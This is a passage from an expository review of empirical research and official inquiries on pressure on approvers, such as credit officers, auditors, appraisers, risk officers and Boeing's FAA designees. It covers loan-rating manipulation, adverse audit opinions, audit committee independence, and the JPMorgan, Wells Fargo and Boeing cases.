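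At two of the banks, Brown and colleagues also had data on which clients defaulted within a year. Loan officers' upgrades helped predict default. Among financially weak clients whose ratings needed no approval, 12.5 percent defaulted, and a one-notch upgrade was associated with a default rate about 4 percentage points lower. Upgrades were about as informative when a credit officer had to approve them, which suggests that loan officers mainly inflated the ratings of clients who deserved some upgrade. But clients whom the credit officers marked down were not detectably more likely to default than others with the same accounts and the same proposed upgrade.

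### Mortgages on either side of a threshold

In contrast to these results, Berg found that a second signature from a credit officer more than halved defaults on mortgages. The study covers about 75,000 applications to a major European bank between 2008 and 2011. The bank's computer rated each application, with 1 the best. From May 2009, for loans of 90 to 100 percent of the home's value, the loan officer could approve an applicant rated 5 without a credit officer's consent, but needed it for one rated 6.

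Borrowers rated 6 should default slightly more often than those rated 5. But under the new rule, 2.54 percent of them defaulted within two years, compared with 4.36 percent of those rated 5. Before May 2009, when loan officers could approve both groups alone, the default rate did not drop between 5 and 6. Berg used a regression discontinuity, which compares loans on either side of the threshold while allowing for the tendency of defaults to rise as ratings worsen. The result implies that a credit officer's involvement cut the odds of default by about two-thirds.

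Berg also compared loans that came under review in May 2009 with loans whose treatment didn't change. The odds of default fell by nearly 60 percent more for the newly reviewed loans. The drop was abrupt and coincided with the change, so a gradual economic recovery is unlikely to explain it.

Loan officers who altered the figures could have distorted the comparison at the threshold. Suppose a loan officer has two applicants who both score 6, and suspects that a credit officer would refuse one of them. The loan officer adjusts that applicant's figures until the rating is 5 and approves the loan alone. The doubtful borrower is now in the unreviewed group with a 5, and the sound one is still in the reviewed group with a 6. The 5s will therefore default more often, and the credit officers will appear to have prevented defaults that the loan officer only moved to the other group.

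The bank had kept the first figures each loan officer entered, so Berg could work out which applications would have needed review if nobody had changed the figures. Berg then used a method called instrumental variables to estimate the effect of review only from differences in review that these first figures predicted. In the example, both applicants would count as 6s, whatever the loan officer did later. The estimated reduction in defaults shrank from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9, so altered figures explain only a small part of the result.

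This method can't catch an officer who enters a false figure on the first attempt, as some officers probably know how to do. In the study of consumer loans, officers who had used the scoring system most in the previous three months made loans that defaulted more often, even after allowing for the number of attempts. Berg, Puri and Rocholl take this as a sign that practised officers need fewer attempts to get the rating they want. However, if many mortgage officers had been doing this, the number of loans just on the unreviewed side of the threshold should have risen after May 2009, and the practice still wouldn't explain the sudden drop in defaults that Berg found among newly reviewed loans.

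Credit officers can halve the default rate while accepting about 80 percent of applications, provided they refuse enough of the applicants who would default. Suppose 5 of every 100 applicants would default. If the credit officers refuse 20 applicants at random, they will turn away one future defaulter on average, and the default rate will stay at 5 percent. If the 20 they refuse include three of the five, two defaulters will remain among the 80 borrowers, and the rate will fall to 2.5 percent.

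In this example, 15 percent of the refused applicants would have defaulted within two years, or about 7.5 percent a year. The bank expected to recover roughly 70 percent of a reviewed loan after a default, so lending to these people would have cost it a little over 2 percent a year. Its average margin was about 1 percent, so on these rough figures the bank saved money by refusing them, even though 17 of the 20 would have repaid.

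Berg considered two other explanations for the reduction in defaults. If credit officers were just more experienced, review should have reduced defaults most for inexperienced loan officers. If loan officers were going easy on established customers, it should have reduced defaults most among those customers. Review reduced defaults by similar amounts in every group, and Berg attributes the reduction to the opposed interests of loan officers and credit officers.

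The bank assigned each credit officer to particular branches, so a loan officer seeking approval always dealt with the same credit officer, by telephone and email. Loan officers could build up goodwill or complain about refusals, and credit officers could learn whose word to trust. Berg's data don't include the conversations, so they can't show whether any loan officer applied pressure, only that review worked well on average despite the opportunity.

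### Why the Swiss and mortgage results differ

Brown and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the kind of information involved. Much of what matters about a small firm is *soft information*, such as an impression of its owner, which is hard to write down or check. A mortgage depends more on *hard information*, such as income and the value of the house. The mortgage credit officers received the documents and could check them, but the Swiss credit officers often had to take the loan officer's word. This explanation fits the Swiss pattern, in which credit officers questioned overrides and left the seven answers alone. It would also explain why loan officers' upgrades predicted default and credit officers' corrections didn't.

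But hard information alone doesn't protect a bank. The consumer-loan bank used only hard information, and its officers falsified it because nobody looked at the documents before the decision. The mortgage credit officers considered more than the figures in the formula. In Berg's example of the old house, the applicants' rating didn't reflect the missing repair budget, but a person reading the file could see the problem. A bank's protection seems to depend on whether the approver can check what the proposer reports and actually does so.

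The two studies also measured different things. Berg compared the default rates of loans with and without review, which reflects everything the credit officers did, including their refusals. Brown and colleagues tested whether clients whom credit officers marked down later defaulted more often. A firm that never gets a loan can't default on it, so the second test misses any bad loans that credit officers prevented.

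A correction can also prevent the default that would have proved it right. At the Swiss banks, a lower rating could lead the bank to ask for more collateral or faster repayment. Suppose a credit officer correctly sees that a client's risk is 10 percent, not 5, and the bank's stricter terms bring it back down to 5. The client will then be no more likely to default than one whose risk was 5 percent from the start, and the correction will seem to have added nothing. Stricter terms can also push a struggling firm into default, which could make corrections look more accurate than they were. The Swiss result therefore doesn't show that review failed to reduce defaults. Testing that would require comparing the default rates of similar clients with and without review, as Berg did. The Swiss data are thin for this purpose, with only 161 defaults at two banks.

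The approvers' pay can't explain the difference, because neither group of credit officers earned more when the bank lent more. Pay may still help explain why review worked at the mortgage bank. When Cole and colleagues paid approvers for each approval, they approved many more loans that later defaulted. If the mortgage bank had paid its credit officers by volume, two people would have had a reason to overlook the missing repair budget. But the right pay isn't enough. The branch managers in New England weren't paid by volume and had their careers at stake, yet defaults still rose when their loan officers began to earn bonuses. Those managers sat on a committee with the loan officer who had interviewed the applicant, whereas the mortgage credit officers worked in another city, read the file for themselves and made the final decision alone.

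## Company audits: what refusing costs auditors and how executives shape audit committees

A bank employs both its loan officers and its credit officers, so it can pay them for different things. A company's auditor works for an outside firm that depends on fees from the companies it audits, so refusing to approve a company's accounts can cost the firm money.

In the United States, a listed company's managers prepare its accounts and run its *internal controls*, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. For example, one employee might have to approve a supplier's invoice and another to pay it. An outside audit firm gives an opinion on the accounts and, except at smaller companies, another on the controls. The auditor must issue an *adverse internal control opinion* if it finds a *material weakness*, a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company won't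 prevent or catch a significant error in time. A company can receive this opinion even if its accounts are correct.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after several accounting scandals, introduced these opinions. It also gave the choice of auditor to an *audit committee*, a group of directors who must be independent of management. The committee should protect the auditor from managers who want a more favorable opinion, though the company still pays the auditor's fee.

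A company can still publish its accounts after an adverse opinion, but the opinion makes its managers look bad, and earlier research has linked such opinions to falling share prices and more expensive borrowing. Managers therefore have a strong interest in a clean opinion.

### Lost business at the audit office

Companies that receive an adverse opinion are more likely to dismiss their auditor. Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, studied this pattern as a way for companies to seek a better opinion. Cowle and Rowe (2022), in *Don't Make Me Look Bad*, asked whether issuing an adverse opinion also makes an auditor less attractive to other companies.

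In their 2019 draft, *Don't make me look bad*, Cowle and Rowe tracked local offices of audit firms from 2004 to 2016, which gave them 4,996 observations, each covering one office in one year. They left out offices with fewer than four clients. The average office had 13 clients, and in about a quarter of the observations, the office had issued at least one adverse opinion.

Their measure of growth excludes clients that left after receiving an adverse opinion. Suppose an office with 20 clients gives one of them an adverse opinion and loses it. Cowle and Rowe compare the next year's client list with the other 19. If the office ends that year with 18 clients, they count a loss of one in 19, or about 5 percent, rather than two in 20.

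Offices that issued adverse opinions still grew more slowly. Colorado State University's *Auditors’ leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests* gives the published figures as 2.8 percent lower growth in clients and 4.2 percent lower fees. In the study's draft, each additional adverse opinion was associated with 2.2 percentage points lower client growth and 6.1 points lower fee growth over the next year. An office with 13 clients would therefore have roughly one fewer client for every three or four adverse opinions. The shortfall shrank in the second year and was undetectable in the third.

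The published study found a larger effect when the company that received the adverse opinion was more visible, or when the weakness affected the whole company. Offices that later issued fewer adverse opinions recovered some of the lost growth.

According to the draft, most of the shortfall came from prospective clients choosing other auditors. Only about 5 percent of companies change auditors in a given year, so a fairly small group of companies can make strictness expensive without threatening anyone. In the earlier inequality for an approver, *B* was the value of the proposer's own business, but an auditor considering a refusal also has to consider the business of companies that haven't hired the office yet and may hear about the refusal.

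### Weak auditors, risky clients and choosy offices

Clients might be leaving these offices because the auditors are bad at their jobs. Adverse internal control opinions separate strictness from incompetence better than most events do, because they embarrass the managers but suggest that the auditor looked carefully. When a company has to correct its published accounts, by contrast, it may drop its auditor for carelessness or out of embarrassment, and an outsider can't tell which. Cowle and Rowe also compared each office with itself in other years and got similar results, so lasting differences in quality between offices can't explain the slower growth, though a temporary problem, such as the departure of a good partner, still could.

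Another possibility is that these offices have troubled clients, which are more likely to have weak controls and to go bankrupt. Cowle and Rowe adjusted for clients' losses, debts and accounting errors, among other things. They also found that offices' client lists became less risky after adverse opinions, which they interpret as a sign that risky companies avoid strict auditors.

But the offices may be turning clients away. Zachary Kowaleski and colleagues have studied whether auditors screen out companies that could damage their reputation, according to the University of Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business. When Cowle and Rowe excluded clients whose auditors had resigned, their results barely changed. However, that test doesn't account for companies that auditors declined to take on, and the shortfall was mainly in new clients. Causation could even run the other way, since an office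 that has already decided to grow slowly has less to lose by being strict.

The draft's evidence on where clients went doesn't establish that they were seeking more lenient auditors. Companies with clean opinions that left an audit office that had issued adverse opinions tended to move to one that issued them to a smaller share of its clients. But about three-quarters of the observations had no adverse opinions, so a company that picked its new auditor at random would usually have moved to a more lenient office too.

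*Are auditors rewarded for low audit quality?* (Ege and Stuber, 2022) provides better support. Ege and Stuber used disclosures specific to the insurance industry to identify cases in which an auditor had plausibly let a client adjust its estimates to turn a loss into a profit. Offices that allowed this later gained market share, mainly because they were better at keeping existing clients that hadn't manipulated their results. Reluctance to take on risky new clients doesn't readily explain this better retention. Ege and Stuber found similar patterns in banking, and across all industries when they measured leniency by how readily auditors warned that a company might not survive. They limit their conclusion to settings where managers value freedom in their reporting and auditors can avoid publicised failures.

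### Partners who lose clients after an adverse opinion

The partner who signs the opinion may have more to lose than the office. *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?* (Bakke, Cowle and colleagues, 2025) found that audit firms were significantly more likely to reassign partners who had given any client an adverse opinion in the previous year.

Ho, in *Study Finds Negative Impact on Audit Partners who Give Adverse Internal Control*, reports the numbers from a March 2023 version. The researchers used opinions filed from 2017 to 2020 and followed assignments through 2021. They had 8,111 yearly observations of clients, to see whether the partner changed, and 6,514 of partners, to see what happened to the rest of their work. Clients whose partner had issued an adverse opinion were about 4.4 percent more likely to have a new partner within a year. The partners'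 portfolios also changed, compared with those of other partners:

| Clients in the partner's portfolio | Growth in average fee per client | Growth in total fees |
|---|---|---|
| All public companies | 9% lower | 14.7% lower |
| Companies that need an internal control audit | 18% lower | 19.6% lower |
| Companies that don't need one | 7.9% higher | 5.7% higher |

For a partner with the average portfolio of $3.27 million in client fees, the 14.7 percent comes to about $481,000 in fees, not personal income. Cowle said in Accounting Today's *Firms remove partners who fault clients' internal controls* that other research links partners' pay to the size of their portfolios, so partners probably lose income too, but the researchers inferred this and didn't observe it.

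In the published version, the effects lasted at least three years. They were worse when the client that received the adverse opinion mattered more to the local office. They were also worse outside the four largest audit firms, perhaps because upsetting a client hurts smaller firms more.

Some reassignments have innocent causes. Partners have to rotate off a client after a set number of years, and a partner whose client leaves the firm loses that client's fees. Bakke and colleagues got the same results after allowing for both. The reassignments also look more like demotions than attempts to lighten the workload of partners with troubled clients, because these partners took on about 10 percent more clients that don't need an internal control audit.

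The firm might instead think the partner did poor work. Bakke and colleagues found no penalty for partners who took over a client that already had an adverse opinion and issued another, so association with a troubled company doesn't seem to be enough to harm a partner's career. This finding doesn't fully rule out concerns about the original partners' work, though. Some of them may have given the same company clean opinions in earlier years, and the firm could blame them, but not a newcomer, for having missed the problem.

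The 2023 version also found that partners suffered most when the adverse opinion was more likely to be a matter of judgement. This fits a penalty for refusing, because a partner could most easily have let the weakness pass in those cases. But the firm could also most reasonably think then that the partner had got it wrong.

If the audit firm is penalizing partners for refusing, it is passing its clients' displeasure on to them. An audit partner depends on the firm for good clients, unlike Gujarat's pollution auditors, who depended on the plants for their fees. Separating a partner's pay from one company's fee would therefore do little good if the firm still rewarded partners for keeping clients happy.

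### Independent committees and powerful chief executives

The audit committee is supposed to stop managers from punishing an auditor who refuses, by taking away their power to dismiss the auditor. In interviews summarized by the American Accounting Association, 21 experienced partners at the four largest audit firms generally thought committees had become more diligent and capable. But they believed that the chief executive or finance chief often had the most influence in practice over hiring and firing the auditor, and that auditors usually settled contentious questions with managers before the committee heard about them.

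In *CEO Power, Internal Control Quality, and Audit Committee Effectiveness*, Lisic, Neal and colleagues (2016) tested how much protection formal independence gives. Every company in their sample had a fully independent audit committee. They scored each chief executive's power using ten characteristics and compared committees by their members' financial expertise.

Companies whose audit committees had more expertise tended to have fewer internal control weaknesses when the chief executive was weak. This link weakened steadily as the chief executive's power grew, and it disappeared when the chief executive was powerful enough. It weakened more where the chief executive made more from trading in the company's shares, which suggests that some of these executives had something to gain from weak monitoring. Lisic and colleagues conclude that an audit committee under a powerful chief executive can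 be effective in form but not in substance.

This conclusion depends on whether a low number of reported weaknesses means that the controls are good or that the auditor is keeping quiet. Lisic and colleagues took it as a sign of good monitoring, while Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014), in *The audit committee*, took it as a sign of silence. The 2014 study found that when committee members were friends of the chief executive, auditors were less likely to report weaknesses, and the companies bought less audit work and manipulated their earnings more. The last two findings make silence the more likely explanation in that study. Lisic and colleagues' 2016 result is harder to interpret, because a committee that both prevents weaknesses and insists on reporting the rest could lower or raise the count.

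Friendships of this kind are common. CPA Practice Advisor (2014) reports that in a sample of about 2,000 American companies, almost 40 percent had audit committees with social ties to the chief executive. On average, nearly half the members of those committees had such ties. These members had met the chief executive through clubs, leisure groups or charity boards, and still satisfied the legal definition of independence. Bruynseels and Cardinaels found no such harm from ties formed through networks where people exchange professional advice, so knowing the chief executive isn't a problem in itself.

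Long service may have a similar effect. *Management's Undue Influence over Audit Committee Members* compared how long executives and committee members had been in their posts. It reports that where this comparison suggested greater management influence, auditors were less likely to warn that a distressed company might fail, and companies shopped more for favourable opinions.

### Who joins the committee

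A chief executive can also weaken an audit committee by influencing who joins it. American rules bar chief executives from the nominating committee, the group of directors that proposes new board members. The rules also require companies to say whether the audit committee includes a financial expert and, if not, why.

In *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts*, Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues (2023) examined 21,039 yearly observations of American companies from 2006 to 2017. They scored each chief executive's power by giving one point for each of 12 characteristics, including chairing the board, having founded the company, long tenure and unusually close ties to the nominating committee. They defined an accounting expert as someone who has prepared or audited a public company's accounts.

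Companies appointed such an expert to the audit committee in about 13 percent of years. Each extra point of chief executive power lowered the chance by one percentage point. A fairly strong chief executive (at the 75th percentile) scored three points higher than a fairly weak one (at the 25th), which Bedford and colleagues describe as a 23 percent lower chance of an appointment.

That percentage depends on the baseline. Bedford and colleagues say they analysed appointments using the 5,990 observations in which someone joined the committee. In 2,776 of those, or 46 percent, the company appointed an accounting expert. A three-point drop from 46 percent is a reduction of about 6.5 percent. The direction of the result doesn't change, but the effect on the choice between candidates is much smaller than the headline figure.

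Experts on the audit committees of powerful chief executives also tended to have less experience, lower professional status and closer social ties to the chief executive, and they were less likely to chair the committee. Some accounting entries depend on judgement, such as an estimate of how many customers won't pay. Bedford and colleagues found that powerful chief executives who made heavy use of such entries were more likely to match analysts' profit forecasts or beat them by no more than a cent, but only where the committee's experts were weak.

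Perhaps good experts simply refuse to work with domineering chief executives. Bedford and colleagues tested this in four ways:

- Some states made it harder for shareholders to sue directors, which should have made nervous experts more willing to join. The link between power and appointments didn't change.
- A seat at a widely admired company should tempt experts despite a powerful chief executive, but companies on *Fortune* magazine's list of the most admired had no more experts than their chief executives' power would predict.
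- Experts were less likely to leave powerful chief executives than weaker ones.
- Powerful chief executives' companies paid their experts less on average, although reluctant recruits would normally cost more.

The last two results are more persuasive because they are the opposite of what we would expect if experts were avoiding these companies. The first two tests detected no effect, but that doesn't prove there isn't one. Few departures and low pay could also mean that the experts who did join were comfortable and not in great demand elsewhere. Bedford and colleagues acknowledge that comparing companies in this way limits what they can say about cause. A long-serving founder's company may differ from others in ways that affect how much accounting expertise it needs.

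The two studies of chief executives point to separate problems. Lisic and colleagues found that the chief executive's involvement in choosing directors didn't explain their result, so a powerful executive may weaken even a committee that someone else selected. The executive could, for example, withhold information from the committee, which is a form of shading that stricter nomination rules wouldn't prevent.

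### What protects an auditor who refuses

Expert committees do seem to protect auditors in some circumstances. Because auditors may stay silent about weak controls, Lisic, Myers and colleagues (2019), in *Does Audit Committee Accounting Expertise Help to Promote Audit Quality?*, looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts, and so probably had weak controls all along. Auditors were more likely to give these companies an adverse opinion when the committee included more accounting experts. Across all companies, auditors who gave adverse opinions were less likely to lose the client if the committee had more expertise, but only where at least two members were experts, perhaps because a single expert is too easy to outvote or ignore.

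The same study found some evidence that both benefits disappeared when the finance chief had influence over the committee, though not when the chief executive did. The protection may not extend to auditors who deliver other bad news. *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality* found no significant link between a committee's expertise and whether a company dismissed an auditor who had warned that the company might fail.

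The risk of a lawsuit makes a wrongful yes more expensive for auditors. In *Disclosure of Internal Control Weaknesses and Auditors’ Litigation Risk*, Chen and Chen report that shareholders who sued a company were less likely to sue its auditor too if the auditor had issued an adverse internal control opinion. That gives auditors a reason to speak up, but mainly about weaknesses that could lead to a visible failure. The risk of a lawsuit offers little protection in cases like those of the lenient insurance auditors, where the failure may never become public.

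Inspectors can act before a failure. In 2009, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American auditors, became concerned that firms were missing material weaknesses and told its inspectors to concentrate on internal control audits. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) measured the share of each firm's inspected audits that had problems in their internal control work, and compared the firm's opinions before and after the criticism. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0 percent after a mild inspection report (at the 10th percentile) and 5.2 percent after a harsh one (at the 90th).

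DeFond and Lennox found that the extra adverse opinions went disproportionately to companies whose accounts were wrong at the time. So firms don't seem to have responded to criticism by refusing more clients indiscriminately, as some home appraisers may have done after 2009. The inspectors' approach may explain why. They examined whether auditors had gathered enough evidence, and never criticised a firm in the sample for failing to issue an adverse opinion. Firms that had issued more adverse opinions didn't get better inspection reports, so a firm could satisfy the inspectors only by doing more thorough work. Fees rose at the large firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, which suggests that those firms did so.

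Some regulators have begun to address what audit firms reward, which inspection doesn't change. A Dutch reform now requires firms to align partners' incentives with audit quality. Nanyang Technological University (2026) reports that Dutch partners' careers increasingly depend on audit quality, and that firms are introducing financial penalties for poor work. Whether this protects a partner who issues an adverse opinion depends on who judges quality. If a client's complaint counts as evidence of poor work, the new penalties could make refusing more expensive for the partner.

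*When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners* (Bakke and Rowe, 2026) suggests that regulators and audit committees watch how firms reassign partners after adverse opinions. This would take little effort, since firms already disclose who leads each audit. Before accepting a replacement, a committee could ask why the previous partner had left.

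## What approvers report in surveys and what official inquiries found

Researchers who study audit and loan records infer pressure from its effects, such as a lost client or an inflated rating. In surveys, they can ask approvers directly who pressured them and what happened when they refused. October Research, which publishes a newsletter for home appraisers, asked appraisers such questions in 2003 and again about three years later, in what it called its 2007 survey. Harney reports in *Appraiser pressure at pandemic proportions* that 55 percent of appraisers in the first survey and 90 percent in the second said someone had tried to influence their findings.

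Among the 1,200 appraisers in the second survey, 71 percent reported pressure from mortgage brokers, 56 percent from estate agents, 35 percent from consumers (typically sellers) and 33 percent from lenders. This ranking fits the economic models, in which proposers who share the losses give better advice. Brokers are often no longer involved when a loan goes bad, whereas investors can make a lender buy back a loan with an inflated appraisal. But the gap between brokers and lenders may be smaller than it looks. In an earlier October Research study of 500 appraisers, described in The Real Deal's *Appraisers pressured to hit the number*, 59 percent reported pressure from loan officers at lenders or mortgage companies.

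Refusing cost appraisers money. In the second survey, 68 percent of respondents said they had lost a client after refusing to raise a value, and 45 percent said they hadn't received payment for an appraisal. Alan Hummel, an executive at a large appraisal firm, described how brokers phoned appraisers with a sale price and hired those who said they could reach it, so refusals made on the phone don't appear in the loan data.

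### What the 90 percent figure means

The 90 percent includes everyone who didn't answer "never", so an appraiser who had received one awkward phone call counted the same as one who received them every week. According to Naked Capitalism's *Real Estate Appraisers Pressured to Give Higher Valuations* (2007), the survey asked whether appraisers felt pressure to "restate, adjust or change values", wording that could also cover a request to correct a mistake.

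October Research gave a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, as expected for a random sample of 1,200. That margin doesn't account for bias in who responded. Appraisers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and Harney gives no response rate. Hummel, whose firm co-sponsored the survey, was calling on Congress to make it a crime to pressure an appraiser.

The rise from 55 to 90 percent is too large to be due to sampling chance. Hummel attributed it to falling sales, which meant that everyone involved needed each remaining deal to go through. This fits the earlier argument that the temptation is strongest when a proposal would fail without help. But by the second survey, appraisers had also had several more years in which someone might have pressured them for the first time.

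A separate survey produced a result close to the lower figure, October Research's 55 percent, although it used a different question and found its respondents differently. In 2004 the Appraisal Foundation gave questionnaires to some 55,000 appraisers attending training courses and got 7,646 back, or about 14 percent. More than half of the residential appraisers felt they had to reach a certain value or risk losing business, according to a la mode's *Appraisal Foundation survey of thousands of appraisers reveals extent of lender pressure*.

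None of these figures shows how often appraisers gave in. *Measuring client pressure and its consequences*, from a la mode, points out that 51 percent of respondents guessed that at least 40 percent of their colleagues sometimes went along with pressure. One trade article misreported this as 51 percent of appraisers who "sometimes go along." Hummel thought the vast majority refused. The respondents' guesses and Hummel's view are opinions about other people, and the appraisal records are better evidence. Complaints continued after the 2009 reform, and within weeks appraisers were telling the Center for Public Integrity about pressure from management companies.

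### Internal auditors told to change their findings

An internal auditor checks other departments of the same company, so the executives under review may influence the auditor's budget and career. The Journal of Accountancy describes a survey of 494 North American heads of internal audit, conducted for the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors. More than half said that someone had directed them at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49 percent had been told not to audit a high-risk area. According to Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors*, 31.5 percent had been ordered to work in low-risk areas so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone.

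An executive who tells an auditor to change a finding isn't always acting improperly, because the auditor may have made a mistake. Keeping auditors out of a risky area is harder to explain innocently. It is a form of bypass, since auditors can't report problems in an area they never examine.

A follow-up survey covered more than 14,500 audit professionals in 166 countries. CFO reports that 23 percent said someone had directed them to suppress or significantly modify a finding they believed to be valid. Another 11 percent preferred not to answer. Larry Rittenberg, who wrote the report on the survey, added the two figures to get a "pressure score" of 34 percent. That counts every refusal to answer as a yes, so it's better to read the result as a range from 23 to 34 percent.

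The worldwide figure is lower partly because the question was stricter, and probably also because the survey included junior staff, who deal less often with top executives. Barclay Simpson's *Are internal auditors under pressure to suppress findings?* reports that heads of audit most often had conflicts with the chief executive (38 percent), while 44 percent of ordinary audit staff said the pressure came from their own department. An audit department can therefore pass pressure down to its staff, much as audit firms seem to pass on their clients' displeasure by reassigning partners.

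### JPMorgan's new risk model

Survey answers rarely show how a particular decision went wrong. Official inquiries can obtain emails and question witnesses, so they can follow one approval step from beginning to end.

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Traders in the bank's Chief Investment Office wanted to keep and enlarge their positions. Risk officers monitored limits on how much the office could put at risk, and traders who breached a limit were supposed to cut back or seek permission. A US Senate subcommittee's report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), counted more than 330 breaches of limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. The bank mostly ignored them or raised the limits.

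In January the office exceeded its limit on value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose on a bad day. Its own staff had developed a new model, and the office pressured the bank's model reviewers to hurry their review of it. The office switched to the new model before the end of the month, and the estimate fell by about half, although the positions were no safer. The switch let the office bypass the limit by changing the formula itself, rather than the figures fed into it, which is what Berg's loan officers had changed. The bank abandoned the model in May.

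The traders also reported their positions at unusually favourable prices, which hid about $660 million of losses from managers who might have stopped them.

### Wells Fargo's customers and risk officers

Wells Fargo needed a customer's consent to open an account, so the customer was the first approver. Branch employees had to meet goals for the number of products they sold. To meet them, many opened accounts without asking the customer, bypassing the approver, and some falsified customers' phone numbers and email addresses. The bank fired about 5,300 people for sales misconduct over five years. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by Wells Fargo's independent directors found that these employees blamed pressure to meet the goals more often than the hope of a bonus.

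The goals came from the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. Its head, Carrie Tolstedt, had a reputation for strong financial results, which she attributed to the sales model. The people with a duty to object if the goals were dangerous included Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's group risk officer; Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer of the whole company; and the internal auditors. Russ Anderson and Loughlin could argue against the goals or complain to someone more senior, but neither had a veto. Loughlin had no power to make a division change anything, and Russ Anderson said she couldn't lower the goals on her own.

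Russ Anderson's position made capture likely. Her duties included challenging the division's pay scheme, yet for about a decade she reported to Tolstedt, who was in charge of it. Witnesses told the directors that Russ Anderson was "running interference" for Tolstedt. In autumn 2013 she also began reporting to Loughlin, who thought she became more open but never open enough.

Tolstedt also put pressure on people who might inform an approver. In September 2012 Lisa Stevens, a senior regional leader, arranged for Loughlin to speak at a meeting of her West Coast managers, two of whom told him about the pressure to sell. Tolstedt then phoned Stevens to tell her to stop talking to Loughlin and to "toe the line". Loughlin said the instruction was ridiculous, and later told Stevens she was free to keep calling him. The next month, Loughlin invited the division's head of personnel to explain its high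 staff turnover to a risk committee. Tolstedt objected, and the presentation didn't take place until the following June.

The directors and the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also described shading by Russ Anderson, who was supposed to check the division's conduct but in these cases presented it favourably to the people above her. In May 2015, OCC examiners asked how many employees the bank had fired for sales misconduct. The OCC (2025) found that she told them about 30 and then another 160, although she had known since 2013 that the bank was firing 1,000 or more a year. According to the directors, she also challenged the firing figures in a report to a board committee, and the final version left them out.

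Russ Anderson denies the OCC's allegations. She testified that the examiners already knew how many people the bank had fired. She also told American Banker that 5,300 dismissals came to less than one per branch per year. That is correct for a bank with 6,000 branches, but the figure includes only the people the bank caught and fired.

The auditors had grown close to the division too. Paul McLinko, who led the auditing of the Community Bank, wanted its leaders to see his team as more of a partner than an auditor. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) cites an email in which McLinko promised that Tolstedt and Russ Anderson would see no "surprises" in reports to a committee. Russ Anderson's edits to a draft audit report also appeared in the final version. Auditors often let a department check a draft for errors, so the edits alone prove little. The promise is more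 troubling because the auditors were supposed to keep that committee informed.

At first, these officials faced few consequences for approving the division's conduct. In 2016, a committee that included the chief auditor, David Julian, gave Russ Anderson the highest rating for risk management and recommended reducing her pay by only $9,100, or 4 percent. By then Julian had received a critical consultant's report and five formal criticisms from the OCC. The bank fired Russ Anderson the next year and, according to the OCC, took back millions of dollars of her pay.

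### How the Wells Fargo cases ended

In January 2025 the OCC fined Russ Anderson $10 million and banned her from banking. It also fined Julian $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million. All three appealed. That April the OCC (2025) settled with Julian for $100,000 and with McLinko for $50,000. In November it replaced the order against Russ Anderson, as Reg Report's *Former Wells banker wins reprieve from order* (2025) describes. She paid nothing and may work at a bank again if she shows its president or chief executive the new order.

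The cases settled before the federal appeals courts could rule on the findings. The OCC maintains that its actions were justified, while Russ Anderson's lawyers say the agency's case never had merit. The retired judge who heard the case for the OCC told American Banker that the agency may have expected to lose on appeal (*OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*). The most reliable evidence is the emails written at the time. The directors' report supports many of the findings, but the directors had a reason to blame managers for a scandal that happened under the board.

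Wells Fargo ended its sales goals in October 2016, which removed much of the reason to open false accounts. It also began emailing customers shortly after an account was opened in their name to confirm that they had authorised it. The email serves as a check on the branch employee, as long as it reaches the real customer.

### Boeing employees who approved Boeing's work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, doesn't have enough staff to carry out every safety review, so it authorises some Boeing employees to do part of the work, including certifying designs and inspecting aircraft. The proposers are Boeing's managers and engineers, who need approvals to stay on schedule. The approvers can refuse in the FAA's name, but Boeing pays them and evaluates their performance, which creates a risk of capture.

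In 2020 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $1.07 million over its factory in South Carolina. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA alleged that approvers in two units had reported to managers outside the structure it had approved. The FAA also alleged that Boeing had put undue pressure on approvers or interfered with them between September 2018 and May 2019. The allegations involved at least four managers (Claims Journal, 2020). Boeing replied that it would not tolerate undue pressure.

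The FAA then interviewed 32 of Boeing's approvers, and in 2021 it told the company that 35 percent of them, about 11 people, had described conditions that didn't support their independence. According to The Tico Times, some said managers had been "shopping" for a cooperative inspector, much as mortgage brokers phoned around for a cooperative appraiser. Others said the pressure wasn't always overt and could come from engineers trying to stay on schedule (Fox Business, *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*). Because so few people had taken part, the FAA planned an anonymous survey of all 1,400 approvers, which Boeing supported (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

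Boeing had already surveyed its approvers in 2019. About 60 percent responded, compared with 30 to 40 percent for a typical survey of this kind, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*. Boeing didn't release the full results of its surveys. Broderick reports in *Survey Flags Concerns Within Boeing's FAA Designees* that in an independent survey backed by the company, many approvers felt less pressure than in the past, but nearly 25 percent still feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns. An approver who expects retaliation for refusing has a reason to say yes even if the expectation is wrong, though the fear doesn't prove that Boeing retaliates.

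Boeing also reorganised how it managed the approvers. In 2024 an expert panel acknowledged this change but told the FAA that approvers still feared retaliation and that the fear affected their ability to do the job, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*. The panel's report followed more than 250 interviews and a review of seven surveys. The FAA wanted annual surveys as part of its reforms. These can track whether the fear declines, but they can't protect an approver from a bad performance review.

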